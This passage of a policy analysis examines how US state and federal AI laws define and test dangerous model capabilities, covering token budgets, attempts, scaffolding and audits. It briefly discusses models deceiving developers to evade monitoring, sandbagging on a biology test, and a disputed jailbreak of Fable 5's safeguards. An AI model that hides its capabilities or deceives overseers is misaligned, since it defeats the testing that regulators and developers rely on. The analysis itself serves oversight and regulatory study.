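Choosing between the misuser and best-effort readings is harder. "Could" favours best effort, since a capability that appears only with a large token budget could still pose a risk. "Foreseeable" favours the misuser reading, because a developer need not plan for methods that nobody has imagined. But a developer can hardly call larger budgets unforeseeable now that AISI has shown how much they improve cyber results. A sensible compromise would be to test for what a plausible attacker could achieve while the model remains in use, though SB 53 does not explicitly require this.

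SB 53 doesn't specify whether a campaign against a thousand companies is a "single incident". GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took over one simulated company and cost $168. An attack on one mid-sized company would rarely cause $1 billion in damage, but a thousand such attacks together might, and a thousand runs would cost about $168,000. A developer that counts each company separately could set a much higher capability threshold than one that adds up the damage.

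### Expert-level assistance and unsupervised attacks

SB 53 does not define "expert-level assistance" either. The phrase could describe the quality of the model's answers or how much they help the person who receives them. Even if it describes quality, the result depends on the test. The biology version of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored higher than human experts on one test and lower on another. One developer could treat the first result as expert-level assistance, while another could wait until a model outscored experts on both tests.

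Test results also depend on the number of attempts allowed. Suppose a model gives an expert-quality answer in one of ten attempts. A trained biologist could read all ten and pick out the good one, whereas a novice might follow a bad one. A developer that scores the best of ten answers therefore assumes a skilled user, even if its framework does not mention one.

For cyberattacks, SB 53's definition does fix one condition, which is that the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", so testers should measure what it can do by itself. An attack by a team that helps the model whenever it gets stuck appears to fall outside this part of the definition, even though such a team might do more damage. In the earlier example, the Code gave reasons to test for both the lone criminal and the ten professionals, whereas this part of SB 53 gives a reason to test for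 the lone criminal.

It is unclear how much human involvement is "meaningful". Someone usually has to choose the target, buy a stolen password and start the run. If those steps counted as oversight, AISI's network tests would not show the capability the law describes, because AISI's staff set the goal and provided access. That reading seems too narrow, since it would exclude almost every attack a criminal starts.

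### Public information and other software

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. This exclusion makes sense for a model that recites a textbook. It also means that a high score on a biology test doesn't by itself show a catastrophic risk. Testers need to establish what people could find without the model, for example by giving the same questions to a group that has only an ordinary search engine.

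This comparison is harder when a model has tools. A model with a web browser may score well partly by collecting public pages, and its developer could argue that the exclusion covers those answers. That argument is weaker if the model combined scattered facts into a working plan, because no public source would contain the plan in a similar form. The exclusion applies only to information that a model outputs, so it does not help a developer whose model breaks into networks itself.

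Another exclusion covers harm that a model causes "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". Scaffolding is other software, so the wording implies that harm from a model and its scaffolding counts if the model's contribution is material. The exclusion therefore does not seem to justify leaving scaffolding out of a developer's tests. It may not change much, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

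Developers still have to decide which contributions are material. They could run the same scaffold with a much weaker model and compare the results. A model contributes little if a hacking program breaks into the test network with either model and uses it only to write a ransom note. If the program succeeds only with the stronger model, that model clearly contributes. The comparison will not always be this clear, because the effects of the model and the scaffold can be hard to separate. In Starace's experiment, the gain from a better scaffold depended on the model, so the scaffold alone did not explain it.

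### The one reference to elicitation

SB 53 refers to elicitation only in its definition of a critical safety incident, which developers must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. An incident can occur when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The definition excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Without this exception, a developer that tested thoroughly for deception would have more incidents to report than one that did not test for it.

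The exception for tests of deception is narrow. If a model deliberately fails a biology test to hide what it knows, the exception would not seem to apply, because the testers designed the test to elicit biological knowledge. The developer may have to report the sandbagging if the test is part of its "monitoring" and the model's behaviour shows a materially greater risk.

SB 53 also makes outside testing easier. Giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer can let testers use a version without safeguards before publishing the report required at release.

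### How a company's own wording becomes the standard

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. If it violates the framework, the state's Attorney General can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer's own promises about elicitation therefore become the legal standard for its tests.

Suppose two companies have identical models, and both have frameworks that require stronger protections for a model that can take over a simulated company network. Company A promises to run 20 attempts of 100 million tokens each and to treat any success as meeting the threshold. Company B promises three attempts of 10 million tokens each. The model succeeds 30 percent of the time with the larger budget, as Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones, and never with the smaller one. Company A is almost certain to see at least one success (1 − 0.7²⁰,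 or 99.9 percent) and must then apply the protections. Company B sees none and releases the model without them, and both companies have complied with their frameworks.

If Company A runs out of time after 15 attempts, it has broken its framework and risks a penalty, even though it tested the model far more thoroughly than Company B. Company A could have avoided this risk by promising only "appropriate elicitation", which almost any test would satisfy.

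A framework can be fairly precise without fixing every setting. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a hypothetical developer might respond to both SB 53 and the EU Code, though METR does not present it as ideal. The August version sets a cyber threshold for an "elicited" model that can solve, with 50 percent reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The attacks must also cost no more than about what it would cost to hire human experts, which implies a rough computing budget. At $100 an hour, eight hours of expert work costs $800, almost five times as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. "Elicited" is still vague, but the draft separately requires state-of-the-art elicitation.

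California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results when it releases a model, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. The summaries do not have to include the token budget, tools or number of attempts used in testing. The developer can also redact details for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety. Those reasons could justify redacting the prompts from a weapons test, but would rarely justify redacting a token budget.

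### What companies have promised

Companies were writing frontier AI safety policies before any law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such policies, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act.

Three companies' 2025 policies made different promises about elicitation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2) told testers to assume that attackers might steal the weights or get past the safeguards, and therefore to test models without safety training. Testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompting. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) called for the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refused, plus fine-tuning in cases such as a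 planned release of the weights. Under Google DeepMind's looser Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.0), the company would seek to give the model appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations.

Their safety margins also differed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model to keep its existing protections if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. OpenAI treated the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model could do. Google DeepMind used alert thresholds meant to warn it before a model reached a dangerous level. None of these commitments includes an estimate of how much a test might have missed.

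An auditor could use OpenAI's wording to fault a company that tested only a model that refused. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to seek "appropriate" scaffolding. Even OpenAI's "best available" wording does not specify the token budget or number of attempts.

Anthropic has since rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, from February 2026, introduced regular reports on the risk from all the company's deployed models, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a section on outside reviewers' access. But Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) says that this policy remains voluntary and that the company uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53.

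The legal force of an elicitation promise can therefore depend on which document contains it. If Anthropic broke a promise made only in its voluntary policy, California probably could not penalise it for breaking its SB 53 framework, though the ban on misleading statements might still apply. The state could argue that the voluntary policy is also a "frontier AI framework", because the statutory definition covers any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. That argument would be harder to win if the company had clearly published a different document as its SB 53 framework.

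### Changing the promise

Under SB 53, a company that finds its own promise too demanding can rewrite it. If the change is material, the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change, and the law does not define an adequate justification. Company A could cut its promise from 20 attempts to five and explain that the extra attempts were delaying releases.

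SB 53's 30-day deadline for publishing a changed framework appears to run from the date of the change. A developer could weaken its framework on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the new text on 31 March. It would still have to summarise its risk assessments at release, but the public would not yet know which rules it had followed. The Attorney General could argue that the old version binds the developer until it publishes the new one, though SB 53 does not settle this.

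The 30-day rule applies only to material changes. Cutting a token budget from 50 million to 2.5 million surely counts as material, because AISI's cyber results differed so much between those two budgets.

It is harder to judge whether a change of wording is material. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified its voluntary policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Readers could have taken the old wording to mean doubling either the overall rate of progress or researchers' productivity, and Anthropic said it meant the overall rate of progress. It called the update minor. But a test of researchers' productivity might not measure the overall rate of progress, so a similar clarification in an SB 53 framework could be material even if the company considers it minor.

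### New York's amended RAISE Act

When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed with legislators to amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 and that it closely follows California's law. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

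The amended Act uses the same capability terms as SB 53 and is no more specific about elicitation. But the text published by the New York State Senate (2026) requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" its thresholds, whereas SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. The difference could matter because a company that promises "appropriate elicitation" has arguably described its approach, but has hardly described in detail how it assesses a threshold.

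New York also gives a regulator more power. A dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could use this power to make developers publish the tools, token budget and number of attempts behind each result. Its authority to require a minimum number of attempts is less certain, because its express power to add requirements concerns reporting and publication.

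New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) would remove much of that doubt by requiring the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. Another bill from the New York State Senate (2026) would make large developers hire outside verifiers, who would report where a framework needs more "clarity and detail" so that compliance is easier to assess. Their reports would identify vague promises like "appropriate elicitation". Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced both bills in May 2026, and the Senate sent them to its Internet and Technology Committee.

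### Illinois and its mandatory audits

Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The House had passed the Senate's text 110 to 0, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records no House amendments. The law's capability definitions are again almost identical to California's. The table shows the differences that matter most for elicitation.

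| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" thresholds | "In detail" how it "handles" them | How it "approaches" them |
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
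| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later. During 2027, a large developer that releases a model must still summarise the assessments it made under its framework. It will presumably use the framework it wrote for California. The summaries must be machine-readable "to facilitate verification of model claims". The format could easily include fields for tools, tokens and attempts, but the Act does not require them.

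The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on frameworks and transparency reports. That section obliges developers to comply with their own frameworks, so auditors will check elicitation mainly against what each company has promised. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the audit duty a shift from transparency to verification, but the audits will verify less than this might suggest.

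The auditor can ask for Company A's test logs, find that it ran 15 attempts instead of 20, and report the difference if it is material. If a company has promised "appropriate elicitation", the auditor can check that someone decided what was appropriate and recorded the reasons, but the Act gives little basis for saying that the decision was wrong.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". These standards cover how to gather evidence and reach conclusions, so they do not specify how many tokens a cyber test needs. But the attestation standards that American accountants use require objective and measurable criteria. A careful auditor might therefore refuse to give a clean opinion on a vague promise, which would encourage developers to write clearer ones.

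Outside standards could give auditors more criteria for checking a company's tests. A framework must describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a company says in its framework that it follows the Code's elicitation rules, an auditor can check its tests against Appendix 3.2. Companies have a practical reason to use one document for several laws, and Anthropic says its compliance framework will serve SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". A promise a company makes to satisfy the EU could then become enforceable in California and open to audit in Illinois.

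The audit duty does not require auditors to test the model themselves. They can see all "materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted documents. These materials should include logs and transcripts, in which auditors would probably find faults like DeepSeek-R1's unfinished answers, but may not include access to the model. If a company promised to stop its tests at 10 million tokens and did so, auditors would find full compliance and miss any capability that appears only with more tokens.

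The developer chooses and pays the auditor. SB 315 forbids payment that depends on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. These rules make a biased audit less likely, but an auditor who wants the job again next year still has a reason to accept a generous interpretation of a vague promise.

### Rules and enforcement

The New York and Illinois Acts take effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53 already applies, but it gives no agency an express power to specify how developers should elicit capabilities. The only regulations it provides for concern incident reporting. The Department of Technology's annual recommendations, first due by 1 January 2027, concern only which models and developers the law covers.

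To penalise a developer for poor elicitation in California, the Attorney General would usually have to show that the developer had broken its own framework. The published summaries may not contain enough evidence, so a case could depend on an employee who had seen the tests. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law by the developer. If the developer had committed to almost nothing in its framework, a weak test might not be a violation. The employee could then claim protection only by reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public.

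### Whether developers should set the conditions

Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it let developers choose how to implement safety measures. The company thought the law shouldn't "lock in specific technical approaches that may not make sense over time". Recent experience supports this view. If California had written a 10-million-token budget into the law in September 2025, that budget would have been too small for Mythos Preview the next year. Anthropic published five versions of its own voluntary policy between February and July 2026, and few legislatures could amend a law that often.

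Developers also know their own models best. They can train a version without refusals, read the model's reasoning and recognise when a tool has failed. Their tests can still be flawed. In 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting or picking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. It also reported that one round of tests had finished three days late, partly because the extra time allowed better elicitation. In response, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

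Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses when no law required it to. Under SB 53, a similar lapse could violate a framework that the company is legally bound to follow. That gives companies a reason to test more carefully, but also to promise less in their frameworks.

In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because some developers' voluntary reports were not consistent or sufficient. Yet the law standardises only the topics that a framework must cover. Two frameworks could cover all ten topics and still use elicitation methods so different that nobody could compare the results.

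A company that tests lightly also saves money, because it pays for fewer runs and is less likely to find a capability that would require expensive protections. The maximum fine for a first violation is only 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and a company that words its promise vaguely enough is unlikely to be fined at all. Concern for reputation and fear of a disaster encourage more thorough testing, and they may be enough for companies whose customers read safety reports closely.

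The need for flexibility is a good reason not to write a token budget into a statute, but a much weaker reason not to make companies disclose the budget they used, since they could still change it as often as they liked. New York's office seems to have the power to require this disclosure once the amended RAISE Act takes effect.

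## Earlier bills and orders that named test conditions

Some earlier bills and orders named elicitation conditions before the current state laws were written. A 2023 presidential order covered what a model could do after easy modifications, and a 2024 California bill covered what outside experts could get it to do. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that mentioned running a model with more computing power. None of this wording is in force today.

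### "Easily modified" in Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the federal government on "dual-use foundation models". The order (Federal Register, 2023) defines these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or "could be easily modified" to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One such task is making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop biological weapons.

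A model could meet the definition even if the company released it with safeguards against the dangerous uses, so its capabilities could not be judged only by how the released version behaved. A low score caused only by refusals, like gpt-oss's in biology, would not have kept a model outside the definition.

"Easily modified" is closest to the misuser reading, because it covers what someone could get from a model with modest effort. But the order did not specify whose effort. An engineer with access to the weights might easily train away refusals, while a novice might fail. Few people would call a modification easy if it took the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed in its gpt-oss tests. It is also unclear whether a better scaffold or a larger token budget "modifies" a model, since the weights stay the same.

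Companies could tell whether they had to report without settling these questions. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting. Until those were set, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order thus relied on compute much as the AI Act does.

The order also directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop guidelines for red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its flaws. Until NIST finished the guidelines, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on certain dangers, including biological weapons and software exploits. The government would therefore have received results from tests with no common conditions.

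President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He revoked the whole order along with others, so the revocation is not evidence that he objected to this definition in particular.

### The outside experts in SB 1047

SB 1047, as Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, had the most demanding definition. The bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), defined a "hazardous capability" as a model's capability to be used to enable certain harms, such as a mass-casualty weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause $500 million in damage. The harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after fine-tuning and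 other modifications by "third-party experts intending to demonstrate those abilities".

This is close to the best-effort reading. The bill's definition of modifications included giving the model tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. That definition and the experts clause together covered tools and scaffolding, fine-tuning, safeguards and the user's skill. Neither mentioned prompts, inference compute or the number of attempts, although an expert would presumably choose good prompts.

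The bill did not define "experts" or specify their budget. Two graduate students working for a weekend might qualify, and so might a team with several million dollars. A developer could hire the students, see no dangerous result and argue that it had met the standard.

Two other provisions would have made that argument harder. To avoid the main duties, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. It also had to allow for a safety margin and for later modifications. A few failed attempts would rarely have been enough, though the bill did not specify the size of the margin.

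The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), describes the second provision, which was in the March version. A developer could not rely on a mistaken finding of safety if the mistake came from ignoring a reasonably foreseeable weakness in its tests. A weakness counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model or a relevant government body had identified it before the model's release. Suppose a company published evidence that stopping at 10 million tokens had hidden its model's hacking ability. A competitor that later released a comparable model could not have relied on a mistaken finding of safety that resulted from stopping at the same point. The required elicitation would have improved with the field, without legislators amending the law.

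### Early objections

A developer had to decide before training whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities. A coalition of industry associations called this a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet. The Senate committee replied that developers only had to determine whether they could rule out those capabilities, and it expected that most could not. Those developers could still train the model if they took precautions, and they would test it after training.

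The coalition also complained that the bill introduced "novel concepts and standards", including for assessing a hazardous capability, and that it applied to fine-tuning by downstream customers. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, thought testers would find it extremely hard to judge in preliminary tests whether a model could cause $500 million in damage. The committee called the wording of developers' obligations "arguably overly vague" and noted how often the bill relied on reasonableness.

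### Comparison with a model that did not exist

SB 1047 also originally used performance to determine coverage. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024, and to any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. This resembles "match or exceed" in the AI Act. Unlike the Act, the bill specified that a model that fell short on one benchmark was still covered if its general capability was otherwise similar.

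SB 1047 left the choice of test conditions to "industry best practices" and standards bodies. Its threshold was roughly ten times the compute of any existing model, according to *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, a June 2024 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This left the bill without a usable reference model, so developers would have had to compare their models with a guess about how a larger one would score.

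Legislators first rewrote this test and then dropped it. In the 16 April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the test was whether a model's training compute was large enough to expect it to perform like a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. By 5 June, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The Assembly committee's analysis does not give a reason for the change. The change meant that the bill could not reach a model like DeepSeek-V3, which used about a thirtieth of the compute threshold, however well it performed.

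### What survived until the veto

The table shows how the main wording changed.

| Version (2024) | Coverage | What developers assess | Conditions named |
|---|---|---|---|
| February, as introduced | 10²⁶ operations, or similar expected performance | "Hazardous capability" | Modifications by outside experts; safety margin |
| 16 April | 10²⁶ operations, or enough compute to expect similar performance | "Hazardous capability" | Modifications by outside experts; safety margin |
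| June, with the Assembly committee's amendments | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million; some heavily fine-tuned models | Risk of "critical harm" | Modifications, with no mention of experts or a margin |
| August, as passed | As in June, plus a $10 million minimum cost for fine-tuned models | Risk of "critical harm" | Modifications; safeguards "as appropriate" |

The Assembly committee removed the experts clause in June, when it replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm". The committee said it wanted to simplify the language, because the bill had alternated between the two terms and defined one by reference to the other. Industry had objected to the older term, but the committee did not give that as its reason, and it did not criticise testing by experts.

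The committee also removed the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities. It cited the catch-22 objection and argued that the bill treated all models above the compute threshold as inherently risky. Removing the exemption also removed the rule about known weaknesses in testing. That was a loss, but developers had one less reason to under-elicit their models' capabilities, since they could no longer avoid the bill's duties by showing that a model was weak.

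Developers still had to describe in detail how their tests assessed the risks of later modifications, including new tools and removed safeguards. They also had to consider copies that other people had fine-tuned. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of every copy fine-tuned with up to nearly a third of the original training compute. OpenAI had said that about 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, could start to change a model's behaviour. The committee compared this with a leaked figure of 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4, about 65 million times as many.

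In the version that the California Legislature passed in August, a company that fine-tuned a covered model became its developer only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The original developer had to take reasonable care to test for the risk from fine-tuning below that level. This roughly capped the fine-tuning that testers had to consider, and OpenAI's attacker with a seven-figure budget falls under the cap. The bill set no token budget or number of attempts for the tests.

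The August text also required a testing procedure that "takes safeguards into account as appropriate", which partly allowed the released-model reading. A developer could argue that filters on its own website reduced the risk, but could not easily argue this for a copy with the safeguards removed. The bill did not specify when it was appropriate to count safeguards.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September. In the part of his veto message that the Assembly committee later quoted, he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". There he objected to the evidence behind the bill, not to the test conditions that remained in it.

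### More computing power in New York's 2025 text

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closest to naming inference compute. According to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*, a large developer had to describe in detail how it tested for an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The description had to cover whether someone could increase that risk by modifying the model, running it with more computing resources, combining it with other software or using it to create another frontier model.

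A developer whose cyber tests stopped at 10 million tokens would have had to explain how it had accounted for longer runs. But the law firm's summary gives no figure for the extra computing, so one developer might have used twice its usual amount and another 50 times.

The wording excludes the released-model reading because it covers more than the product as sold. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology policy blog, noted that developers' protocols also had to address risks from third-party uses outside the developers' control. The other two readings are harder to choose between. "Misused" suggests a bad actor, but the summary sets no limit on that actor's skill or money, and without one the misuser reading comes close to best effort.

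Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes another duty that would have exposed weak elicitation. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests, for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Replicating an agent test requires knowing its tools, token budget and number of attempts, so developers would have had to record all three.

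Governor Hochul proposed a complete rewrite of the Act before signing it. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the talks appeared to reach a stalemate, because she treated her proposal as her best offer and legislators would not agree to weaken the Act that much. Legislative leaders then won some changes. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews writes that the reduced duties followed pressure from the technology industry. These accounts concern the Act as a whole and do not show that anyone objected to the clause on computing resources.

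The 2026 amendments replaced the testing clause with a list of framework topics modelled on California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the security of model weights and risks from internal use among them. The original bill was more specific about elicitation than the text that replaced it, although Hochul had complained that the bill lacked "adequate specificity".

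### "Dangerous capability" in the drafts of SB 53

In July 2025, SB 53 still had a separate definition of "dangerous capability". The Assembly committee's analysis that month, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), defines it as "the capacity of a foundation model" to do any of four things, including providing expert-level help with a weapon and evading its developer's control. The definition did not mention tools, budgets, attempts or safeguards, so it did not favour any of the three readings.

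By September, legislators had folded this definition into "catastrophic risk". The committee's September analysis lists the move among changes made to address opposition concerns, but doesn't identify who had objected to the definition. The merger removed no elicitation conditions, since the definition had none, but it changed what testers should look for. In July, a dangerous capability included the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The September wording covers only unsupervised attacks, so a model that helped a team of professionals carry out an attack would have fitted the July definition much more easily.

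The July draft also counted damage from a single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the final law mentions only a single incident. Under the earlier wording, damage from a thousand cheap attacks on different companies could more clearly have been counted together. But the final law also broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for deaths and serious injuries from more than 100 people to more than 50.

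The disclosure rules changed more. The July text would have required a developer to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail", explain how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments, and report how much access outside testers had before release and for how long. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer would also have had to disclose any limitations in the assessments behind its decision. The September text requires only the general description and summaries that became law. The committee called this "simplifying disclosure requirements". This change mattered more for elicitation than the loss of the definition, because a developer can hardly explain how to reproduce a test without giving the conditions it used.

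## US federal rules and government testing guidance

California, New York and Illinois decide which models to cover by counting training operations, so they don't need to test models to determine coverage. In June 2026 the federal government decided instead to identify the most dangerous models by testing them, but it kept the test secret.

### A classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross that threshold. The order sets no compute threshold and does not mention tools, token budgets, attempts, fine-tuning or safeguards.

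A developer can ask the government whether a model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Both steps are voluntary, and the order says nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing.

One advantage of this arrangement over the AI Act is that the developer doesn't have to guess what "match or exceed" means, because the NSA chooses the test conditions. If the NSA uses the same conditions for everybody, equally able models should get the same answer. But a developer must first decide to ask, and a company that stopped its own cyber tests at 10 million tokens might not ask because it honestly thinks its model is far below the threshold.

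Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations called defining a covered frontier model the order's most consequential provision and the hardest to carry out. Just Security explains part of the difficulty by comparing models with drugs. Scientists can test a compound with a known formula, but a model's behaviour depends on fine-tuning, how people use it and what other systems it connects to. A threshold means little unless it accounts for those conditions, and outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA's does.

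Developers could train on published test questions, and a detailed cyber test might help attackers. These are good reasons to keep the tasks secret, but they hardly apply to the test conditions, since publishing a token budget or a number of attempts reveals no answers. Tech Policy Press criticised the order for creating a "classified yardstick", and the criticism seems right, at least about the test conditions.

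### The unpublished framework

The White House went through the finished framework with companies on 4 August. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The public knows the framework's contents only from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks.

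"State-of-the-art" has the same weakness as "most advanced" in the AI Act, since it compares a model with others without fixing a common test. The classified benchmark may supply one, in which case the NSA has a more precise definition than the companies expected to volunteer their models.

Excluding open models is hard to justify by capability, because the same model would pose at least as much risk with open weights as with closed ones. For an open model, the misuser reading comes close to the best-effort reading, which is why OpenAI tested gpt-oss so severely. The administration may have other reasons to exclude open models, such as its support for them.

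Axios also reports that officials encouraged companies to share versions as close as possible to public release. Testing a late version avoids under-eliciting a model that is still in training. A late version also has most of its safeguards, so it suits the released-model reading but is a poor basis for the other two. To learn what a thief could do with the weights, officials would also need a helpful-only version. It is not publicly known whether they ask for one.

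Secrecy may also weaken the framework. Semafor reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer because they knew too little about the review. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) noted that the administration had still not published the framework and listed which models it covers as an open question.

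The government's own testers have also had to publish less. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models before release under agreements with developers. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials then told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the order. Those reports were one of the few places where developers could see how a federal tester ran its tests.

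### The export-control letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. It told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

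The letter did not give a capability finding. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other applies where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Both are conclusions about risk, and a developer cannot tell from them which test result would lead to the same treatment.

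The public knows about the technical dispute only from statements outside the letter. A tester had found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026) sets out the two accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's response had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

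Anthropic replied that the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which the company said other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic had also red-teamed the safeguards for thousands of hours with the US government, AISI and others, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities.

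The two sides were partly arguing about different capabilities. Sacks's claim is about what an attacker could get from the model, which is the misuser reading. Anthropic's evidence about its safeguards is about the same thing, but its comparison with other models is about how much Fable 5 adds to what an attacker already has. Both sides could be right about the demonstration. A jailbreak might give access to a serious capability even if its first user found only trivial bugs. Thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak don't prove that none exists, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one.

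Testers could have narrowed the disagreement with a fairly simple experiment, giving the same code, tools, token budget and number of attempts to three set-ups: Fable 5 with the jailbreak, Fable 5 with its safeguards removed, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as sold. If the jailbroken Fable found no more than GPT-5.5, Anthropic's account would be more plausible. If it found nearly as much as the version without safeguards, the government's account would be more plausible. Neither side has published such a comparison.

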